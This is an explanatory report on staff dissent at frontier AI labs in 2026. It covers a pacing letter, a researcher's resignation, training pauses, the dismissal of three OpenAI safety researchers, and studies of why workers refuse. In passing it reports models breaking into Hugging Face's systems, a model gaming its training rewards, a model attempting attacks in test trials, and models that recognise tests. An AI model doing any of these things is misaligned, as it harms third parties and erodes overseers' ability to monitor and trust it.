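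An employee who signs alongside the chief executive takes little risk, so outsiders cannot tell from the 1,324 signatures how many signers would give up money or a job for the same cause. The signers also did not threaten to resign or refuse any work if the government did nothing or their employers went ahead too fast, so the letter added no penalty for any company that carried on as before.

The signers had a good reason to look beyond their own employers, since pressure on one lab doesn't slow its rivals. If only governments can slow the whole field, executives were useful allies in persuading them. A critic could still see the letter as lobbying, because executives who ask the government to act can keep building until it does.

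Management's support also gave employees an argument they could use later. A chief executive who has publicly said that the world may need to slow down will find it harder to dismiss staff who think the time has come. But staff can use this argument only if they are willing to disagree openly with an employer that wants to continue.

### Coxon resigns

Coxon announced his resignation in a series of posts on X on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from vast amounts of data. He said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

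He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". In his view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would act as responsibly.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race would have to do so. He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. His warning was therefore mainly a prediction about how competition would affect a careful company. Like Leike's complaint in 2024, it would be hard to report as a specific danger under California's SB 53.

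He left Anthropic after four months, and employees' shares don't begin to vest until six. If he had waited until early November, he would have owned some shares when the company went public later that month. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which may have made it easier to afford to leave. He had also attacked OpenAI, at the risk of lowering the value of his own shares, which makes it less likely that he was trying to help OpenAI against a rival.

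The researcher had been at Anthropic for four months and was probably not hard to replace, so his departure alone put little pressure on the company. He had far more influence through publicity. By 10 September his post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Another article in Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. It attributed the greater effect of this warning to the post's reach and a more receptive public.

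### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Replies from two of Coxon's colleagues made his warning harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

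Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, replied in a personal capacity that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Both men confirmed that people at Anthropic sincerely feared the technology they were building. Their published remarks did not support Coxon's charge that the company was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger's comment that the company was trying its best counts against that charge. Their replies are strong evidence of what staff believed, because two team leaders had little to gain from alarming investors ten weeks before a share offering. The replies are weaker evidence that the danger is as large as Hubinger thinks. His estimate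 was not unusual. Nolan notes that the typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from losing control of advanced AI at 10%.

Hubinger and Marks could evidently speak more freely than the people who left OpenAI in 2024 under non-disparagement agreements. Marks attributed companies' decisions to keep building to commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. Both men carried on working after speaking out, and a lab can easily tolerate such candour as long as the people who voice it keep doing their jobs.

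### What the labs paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work that summer. Much of it was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Paused | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, for longer | Cybersecurity tests, from 23 July; riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models, for several weeks |
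| Resumed | Largest run on 28 August | Cybersecurity tests and most reinforcement learning, by 31 August |
| Still on hold at the start of September | Some smaller experimental runs | Some high-risk training environments |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two main reasons for the company's pause: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that level, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. In February, Anthropic had removed its own promise to halt training.

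The letter very likely did little to cause these pauses. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests five days before the letter appeared, and it had already slowed down for safety reasons earlier in the year. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training in February after a model learned to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments for about a month. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, privacy and reliability work.

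The break-ins gave staff a reason to sign the letter and managers a reason to pause, so the letter and the pauses would have come close together even if neither had influenced the other. The signers did influence how OpenAI described its decision, since the company adopted their word "pacing". Employees, especially those who investigated the incidents, may also have argued for the pauses in private, but no published account shows this.

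OpenAI has given some of its staff more power to pause work. When its new monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An engineer can therefore stop a run under this rule without having to defy a manager and risk a career. But the rule covers only what the monitors detect, so it would not help someone who thought the company as a whole was moving too fast.

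### What they kept building

Nolan reported that on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) instead describes the 28 August event as the restart of its paused large reinforcement-learning run for future versions of Astra. Both accounts probably refer to the same run. OpenAI resumed its most ambitious training exactly one month after the letter and ten days after announcing that it was on hold.

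OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. As evidence that the model was safe enough, it described a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, in which models could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, attempted an attack in 56% of trials without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and Coxon had told Axios that today's models "know when they're being tested".

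Gizmodo accused the labs of paying "lip service" to a coordinated slowdown while they continued to train and release models. The criticism fairly describes their overall direction, since neither company gave up a model or stopped for more than a few weeks. But their new precautions did take time and computing power. Both companies delayed research to strengthen their test environments, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitored.

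In its explanation, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of pacing. Pacing within a company means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict, which Anthropic argued its pauses did. Pacing across the industry requires coordination between companies and governments, and Anthropic wanted a lawful and verifiable way to do this "as soon as possible". The pauses are good evidence that both labs will interrupt training to fix a specific security failure, but they are not evidence that either would hold back a more capable model because the whole field was moving too fast.

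### The chief executives' calls for a slowdown

Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In a passage reprinted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. OpenAI had restarted its largest run nine days earlier.

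By 12 September, Amodei had followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

Amodei's essay appeared within four days of Coxon's resignation. Coxon may have affected its timing and certainly helped to create a large audience for it, but Amodei would probably have argued for a slowdown that autumn even if Coxon had stayed. He had signed the July letter, and Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause. He wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

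Karpf objected that AI companies should not be allowed to police themselves. He accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Anthropic would keep its lead if every company slowed down equally. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, questioned whether the companies meant what they said. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

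The Trump administration and its allies in Congress rejected a slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. David Sacks, who had shaped the administration's hands-off approach, told Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down without waiting for permission.

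Bessent's argument is strong against a pause by the United States alone, but the July signers had not asked for that. They wanted an international effort to develop tools, which could also help each country check whether the other was slowing down too. Sacks's reply was harder for Amodei to answer, because Anthropic could slow its own work at any time. The labs did face a legal obstacle to acting together, since competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. According to Saunders, Congress had already written the antitrust bill the labs wanted, but the House was due to vote that week on a different bill, about the cost of supplying power to AI companies.

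### Amodei's proposals for legislation

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out what he wanted Congress to require of frontier labs:

- assessments of the risks of their models;
- testing and audits by outsiders;
- independent evaluators who work inside the labs, with access like an employee's;
- a "speed limit", under which a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one;
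- government power to block risky training.

The speed limit addresses the July signers' main worry, that AI will improve itself faster than people can follow. Its effect depends on how long a lab takes to build each model. The table shows how many models a lab could complete in 720 days, assuming for simplicity that all work on the next model stops during the wait.

| Time to build one model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
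|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 30 days | 24 | 16 | 8 | 6 |

A 90-day wait would cut the number of models by almost half if each took 120 days to build, and by three-quarters if each took 30. The rule would therefore restrict a lab more as AI sped up its research. People and older models could keep working during the wait, so the actual slowdown would be smaller.

Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this delay to itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It did so without waiting for its rivals, which goes further than calling on others to act. But the delay is at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require, and it would have the least effect while models still take months to build.

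*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In December 2026, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. In October, he had objected more specifically to a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that he argued would eventually cover much smaller companies. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier labs (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

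This objection is reasonable, because as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold would gradually cover more companies, many of them less able than Anthropic to pay for audits. Congress could address this by raising the threshold over time. The broader charge of regulatory capture is less convincing when applied to the speed limit, which would first restrict the labs with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

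Lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, after the break-ins but before Coxon resigned. His resignation probably made AI risk harder for politicians to ignore, but there is no clear evidence that it led to a particular proposal. The July letter's signers asked for tools without specifying any. The most detailed plan to follow the letter came from Amodei, who runs one of the companies the tools would restrain.

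## OpenAI, autumn 2026: staff win a dispute, and three safety researchers are dismissed

The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the US government to act on AI, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding a political group that campaigned against candidates who wanted to regulate it. Employees objected, and he told them he had no plans to give the group the second $25 million it was expecting. The press reported this on 30 September 2026. News broke a day later that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

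### The president's donation

Brockman and his wife, Anna, supported Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) formed in 2025 to help elect candidates friendly to the AI industry. The candidates it campaigned against included Alex Bores, who lost a congressional primary in New York (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). The group had said the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

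Brockman called the donation personal, but some employees thought OpenAI's leaders were using it to block regulation. At a tense meeting in May, staff pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's ties to the group, an employee said in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. They were also unhappy with OpenAI's own lobbying, including its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

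Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, showed staff a preview of a blog post on 1 June, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor report based on internal Slack messages. The published version, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), stated that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that the company had never donated to a super PAC. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, was pleased that staff could now show the post to people working in Congress.

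Ten days later Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he had been thinking hard about how to change its direction, and that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". This became public only when The New York Times obtained the message.

### How much the staff won

Brockman's message is good evidence that employees influenced him, because he was writing to them and mentioned the effect on them. But the second payment was already late. Leading the Future had said in February that the payment would arrive by the end of March, so Brockman may have had doubts before the May meeting.

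Outside pressure is the main alternative explanation. The public had turned sharply against AI and data centres, and Yildirim describes links with the group as "almost poisonous". In September about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party's leaders to refuse its money. Their letter came three months after Brockman's message, so it cannot have caused his decision, but the group was already controversial by June. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, attributed the reversal to pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. That is probably right, although the Alliance had an interest in calling it a victory.

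Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current OpenAI employees gave the Alliance more than $215,000. News of their donations appeared in July, after Brockman had told staff that he did not plan to give more. The $25 million he held back was more than 100 times what they gave, so if staff complaints even partly caused his decision, they affected the campaign far more than the donations did.

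The concession was limited, though. OpenAI gave up no product or customer, and Leading the Future kept the first $25 million, as well as $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The blog post also didn't mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the group. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated organisation, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of its four funders and that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that OpenAI had provided any money.

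The changes in OpenAI's lobbying may matter more. In the weeks after staff complained, the company dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one. It later backed a California bill on independent audits at the last minute. According to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026), researchers and other employees say they helped bring about this shift. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

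OpenAI replied that it welcomed internal debate but that its policy positions ultimately depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. Executives also had a political reason to change course, since they had come to expect some regulation and wanted to shape it. Staff probably made the shift faster or larger, but OpenAI might have moved in the same direction without them.

The outcome of the dispute did not weaken Brockman's position at OpenAI. In August he told the chief revenue officer that her time there was ending. By November he was pushing the company towards cybersecurity and a "showdown" over safety, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

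### Three researchers lose their jobs

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. All three did work that required them to deal with people outside the company or to see sensitive material.

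Tomek Korbak studied monitorability, or how far people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought. He had investigated why this had become harder with OpenAI's Astra models. He was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, worked on the same investigation. He was also trying to get AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models monitorable. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had coined the term "pacing", which appeared in the title of the July letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

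On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They argued that they had followed OpenAI's working norms at the time. If the company could suddenly dismiss people for conduct it had treated as normal a month earlier, they wrote, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". The table combines the letter with what each of them posted on X.

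| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and worked in coordination with board members and senior executives |
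| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

They also denied leaking information for an article about a supposed new model design that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. Colleagues were also passing on a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but the researchers said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

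The three did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to:

- keep its September promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR;
- avoid developments that make frontier models harder to monitor, for as long as safety depends on monitoring them;
- publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

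### OpenAI's account

When the news broke, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October, the day after their letter appeared, the company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies" and committed a "significant breach of trust". It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

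In a statement quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and said OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations. Publicly, the company said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

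OpenAI gave up little at the time by agreeing with the recommendations. Outsiders can check later whether METR keeps its access and whether the company publishes rules for working with outside groups. The request about monitoring would be the hardest to honour, since OpenAI might have to give up a more capable model if people could not follow its reasoning.

### What outsiders can establish

The two sides agree on more than their statements suggest. Korbak and Balesni accept that they spoke to outside organisations, and Wang accepts that she opened an executive's email. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the rules allowed what the three researchers did.

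OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". They may both be partly right, because a general rule against sharing confidential information could have been clear even if nobody had settled how it applied to an investigator the company had invited in. But if Korbak knew the rules were unsettled, he had a reason to get written permission before sharing anything doubtful, and the letter does not mention whether he did.

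OpenAI has published neither the policies nor a description of what each researcher shared. Employers often have good reasons not to discuss a dismissal in public, such as the employee's privacy, possible lawsuits and the risk of revealing the secret, but these do not explain withholding the details from the employee. Korbak says OpenAI did not tell him what he had wrongly told METR, or when, and put nothing in writing. If so, he could not defend himself, and his colleagues could not learn from his mistake.

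The researchers' account is also incomplete. None of them responded to NPR's interview requests, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Balesni's claim that board members and senior executives knew about his work is one of the easiest to check, because OpenAI could confirm or deny it without revealing anything confidential.

Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. It looks suspicious that two of the three had investigated one of OpenAI's worst security failures. But anyone doing that work would see unusually sensitive information and talk to outsiders a lot, and so would have more chances to break a rule by accident. OpenAI's dismissal of two safety researchers over alleged leaks in 2024 is ambiguous in the same way. The public evidence is not enough to tell whether the company was enforcing its rules or getting rid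 of critics. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* still reported the same explanations from both sides.

### How unclear rules keep people quiet

The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. For colleagues who do not know exactly what the three did wrong, the safest response is to avoid everything the three were known for, including close contact with METR, discussions with other companies and open disagreement.

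An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 100 researchers each have something useful to tell an outside evaluator. Company policy permits 80 of these disclosures and forbids 20, but nobody can tell which is which. Each researcher would lose $3 million in pay and equity if dismissed, and would give up at most $200,000 to get the information to the evaluator.

| Situation | Chance that the disclosure breaks a rule | Chance of dismissal if it does | Expected loss | What the researcher does |
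|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear rules, before the dismissals | 20% | 5% | $30,000 | Speaks |
| Unclear rules, after the dismissals | 20% | 50% | $300,000 | Keeps quiet |
| Clear rules, permitted disclosure | 0% | 50% | $0 | Speaks |
| Clear rules, forbidden disclosure | 100% | 50% | $1.5 million | Keeps quiet |

While the rules are unclear, a few dismissals are enough to silence all 100 researchers, which prevents 80 proper disclosures along with the 20 improper ones. With clear rules, the company could punish violations just as harshly and still hear from the 80 researchers whose disclosures are proper. The written guidance that the researchers requested would therefore help OpenAI protect its secrets as well as help staff speak.

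Whistleblower law does little to reduce this uncertainty. California's SB 53 probably does not cover everyday conversations between a researcher and an evaluator like METR, where staff might mention a worry too vague to report formally.

OpenAI does need confidentiality. Its safety researchers may know how a model breaks into computer networks, or which weaknesses the company has not yet fixed, and criminals could use either. Balesni's project involved OpenAI's competitors, which would benefit from learning how OpenAI designs its models. If each researcher decides alone what is safe to share, the company cannot keep track of who knows what.

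Careless handling of secrets can also weaken safety work. Executives who expect leaks will show safety staff less, and staff cannot warn anyone about a new model whose design they have not seen. So it is reasonable for OpenAI to say that it needs "a high degree of trust" to do its work. But the same researchers must also be able to trust OpenAI, because it depends on them to report problems early. In the summer, it had failed to act in time on what an internal team noticed about its models.

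It is too early to know how many employees have become more cautious. The claim that they have comes mainly from the three researchers, who no longer work there and have an obvious grievance. Fear is also hard to measure from outside, since a researcher who decides not to call METR leaves no record. Curi found that the most sought-after researchers were still criticising company strategy openly online, but they can easily find another job, so their openness is weak evidence of what junior colleagues would risk.

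### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI around the same time and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". He says he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, and after three and a half years he was among its longest-serving employees. TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the dismissals, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

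Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He argued that this method "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", because the company discovers some flaws only when something goes wrong. He wrote that the failures get bigger as systems become more capable. His examples were the Hugging Face break-in and the further cases of rogue agents that OpenAI kept discovering.

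His argument does not require the company to become more careless. Suppose each new release has a 20% chance of a serious failure, and the harm from a failure doubles with every release. Over ten releases, the company should expect two failures, and the tenth release would account for half of the expected harm. To keep the expected harm from rising, the company would have to halve the chance of failure with each release.

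The best argument for iterative deployment is that some faults appear only in use, and it is better to find them while models are weak. This argument was strong when the likely failure was a chatbot giving a bad answer. It is weaker when a model can break into another company's systems, because the harm may be irreversible and falls on people who never agreed to the risk.

Robinson wanted AI companies to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection, so that one human error could not cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. Those industries also learned a lot from accidents, and their engineers understand their machines far better than anyone understands a frontier model. OpenAI could still copy their redundancy and slower planning, even if it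 could not foresee every fault.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He also cited stronger security in its test environments, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that would catch worrying behaviour earlier in training.

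OpenAI's pause in the summer partly supports both men's views. The company held back its largest training run, but partly because its models had already broken into Hugging Face, which fits Robinson's description. Earlier monitoring would answer more of his criticism if it led the company to stop runs before they caused harm.

Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for changes in staffing and culture. But he wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come largely from outside the company.

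## Why individuals refuse, stay or organise

David Robinson left OpenAI unsure whether he should have stayed and fought. Many employees with doubts about their work face the same choice, and few explain their decision publicly. Surveys, interviews and experiments give some idea of why people refuse, but most of this research covers software workers or the general public, not the much smaller group who train frontier models.

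### What AI researchers say they object to

The two best-known surveys date from the years just after the Maven protest. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, surveyed 160 AI professionals in US industry about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Most felt positive or neutral about it, and they were more willing when the project had a humanitarian purpose. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons but objected much less to other military uses, especially logistics.

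The typical AI researcher at that time objected to particular military uses of AI rather than to having the military as a customer. Anthropic's two red lines in 2026 were close to the uses that researchers objected to most strongly. Employees who demand that their company refuse all classified work, as in the Google letter of April 2026, are asking for agreement from people who may not object to most of what an army does.

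Both surveys measured opinions, which people can express without giving anything up. The surveys also predate ChatGPT, and people who have joined a lab since its release knew much more about what they were joining.

Newer evidence comes mostly from people who have already left. In October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to a summary by the Chinese outlet Huxiu, some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and others thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. They had known about the risks when they joined, and some had joined because of them. But they lost trust in the companies and their leaders, who by some accounts listened carefully, promised change and then did nothing. Eight people who agreed to be interviewed cannot represent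 everyone who left or stayed. Still, their accounts suggest that a lab can lose employees even if it does only what they foresaw, if they stop believing that it will respond to them.

### What employees feel able to do

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software workers and interviewed 21 about their own ethical concerns. These ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist, and included military work, surveillance and advertising. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because they feared for their own positions or because the company had reasons to carry on. The study's title, *It's about power*, summarises its main conclusion. Training engineers to notice ethical problems does little for those who lack the power to act on them.

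Engineers in that study saw product managers, who set a team's priorities, as the people they had to convince. To find out whether product managers felt they had that power, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 in the United States, mostly in technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in several countries who worked in product management and used generative AI. The managers described themselves as guardrails who upheld standards set by senior leaders, and did not think they had independent authority over what shipped. An engineer can therefore take a concern to a manager who also feels that the decision belongs to someone else.

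The managers did less because they were unsure what responsible AI required and felt that responsibility lay with everyone and so with nobody. Commitment from leaders and clear company principles were associated with more action, with some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely. (If that figure refers to odds, as results from this statistical method often do, the share of managers following a practice would rise from 10% to about 61%, for example.) Managers could review their own team's work or protect private data without anyone's support, but they needed the organisation's support to run an audit or delay a product.

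This finding is discouraging for anyone who would rely on individual conscience, because most people hope that worried staff at a frontier lab will delay a product. The finding is limited, however, because respondents reported their own behaviour and many only used AI tools in their daily work. The survey also cannot show that leaders' commitment caused the difference, since conscientious people may choose to work for conscientious companies.

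### Who takes work that others find immoral

People choose an employer before they decide whether to object to its work. Schneider, Brun and Weber studied that choice in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020), using surveys, wage data and laboratory experiments. They found that jobs perceived as immoral pay more. Because such jobs might also differ in other ways, the researchers created immoral work in the laboratory, and it paid more there too. They separately measured how much each person minded acting immorally, and those who minded least were the most likely to end up doing the immoral work.

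Suppose 100 equally skilled engineers could work on a surveillance system, and the extra pay each would need to accept the job ranges from $2,000 to $200,000 a year in equal steps. If the company needs 20 of them and pays everyone the same, it must offer a premium of $40,000, which is just enough for the twentieth. The people it hires would have accepted $21,000 on average, compared with $101,000 for the whole group. The company therefore pays a premium for the work and also, without trying to, hires staff who are unlikely to protest about it.

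Self-selection among job applicants is a serious problem for anyone hoping that employees will restrain their employers. A company with a bad reputation would face less dissent over time, because the people who would have dissented never apply. Departures reduce dissent further, as in Hirschman's example of the declining school.

Frontier labs fit the pattern only partly. Their pay is very high, but scarcity of talent explains much of that, so the salaries don't measure guilt. Many people joined Anthropic because they feared AI and thought the work was the most moral thing they could do. The experiment would predict no pay premium for them. The sorting result applies better to a specific contract, such as one for classified military work, whose terms may, over several years, change who wants to join the company.

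### What moves a person to refuse

Distance from the harm makes compliance easier. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram's *Obedience to Authority* (1974) describes many variations of the experiment, some with 40 volunteers each.

| Situation | Volunteers who went on to the strongest shock |
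|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks, and the volunteer does a supporting task | 92.5% |
| The volunteer gives the shocks and hears the victim through a wall | 62.5% |
| The victim is in the same room | 40% |
| The volunteer must hold the victim's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| Two other people giving the shocks refuse to continue | 10% |

Most AI work is closest to the first row. A researcher who improves a model's general reasoning supports every use of the model, good or bad, and rarely sees any of them. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found something similar in ordinary software, where engineers feel detached from what the finished product does to people because companies build it from many separate parts. Maven was unusual because Google's staff could tell from the word "drones" what the images were for.

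The experiments have well-known weaknesses. Some volunteers later said they had suspected the shocks were fake. Sessions also lasted about an hour under an experimenter's direction, whereas an engineer has months to think, talk to friends and look for another job.

The last row of the table concerns other people's behaviour, which probably matters more at a lab than distance does. After two other people refused, most volunteers defied an authority they would otherwise have obeyed. Reis draws on the related theory of critical mass, which holds that collective action needs a minimum number of people or amount of money to start. Suppose that at a company of 100 people, ten will sign a petition whatever happens, 30 will sign once they see ten names, and the other 60 will sign once they see 40, so everyone signs. If one of the first ten is on holiday, the petition stops at nine names, although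 opinion in the company is almost the same. A manager, or any of the 91 people who did not sign, could conclude from those nine names that hardly anyone cared.

This makes internal mailing lists and public letters more important than they look, and it makes a petition with few signatures poor evidence that employees are content.

Money and immigration status affect how much a person can risk, though financial security alone doesn't give anyone a reason to speak up. Widder and colleagues found that precarious personal circumstances limited what engineers did about their concerns, and Sum and colleagues make a similar point about foreign staff on H-1B visas. An H-1B holder who loses their job usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

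Professional identity can discourage dissent or motivate it. Jacob Coxon said that his job at first felt much like other mathematical research, with the philosophical and strategic questions left to other people. An employee who thinks of the work this way has no professional reason to ask about its effects. Sum and colleagues write that the technology industry celebrates individual talent and enterprise, which encourages people to see success as a personal achievement and makes collective action feel foreign. But someone who took the job to make AI safe, or to help run electricity grids, can judge the employer against that purpose and may feel betrayed when the company departs from it.

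It is easier to refuse when somebody has crossed a clear line. Alex Turner had a definite moment to resign when the company signed a contract without limits, but there is no such moment when models gradually become too powerful, because each month resembles the last. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, recommends that people joining a lab publish their red lines beforehand, so that friends can hold them to account. This advice is sensible and easy to follow, though Google DeepMind's leaders had signed a public pledge on autonomous weapons, and nobody could make them explain how it fitted the Pentagon contract.

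### The replaceability argument

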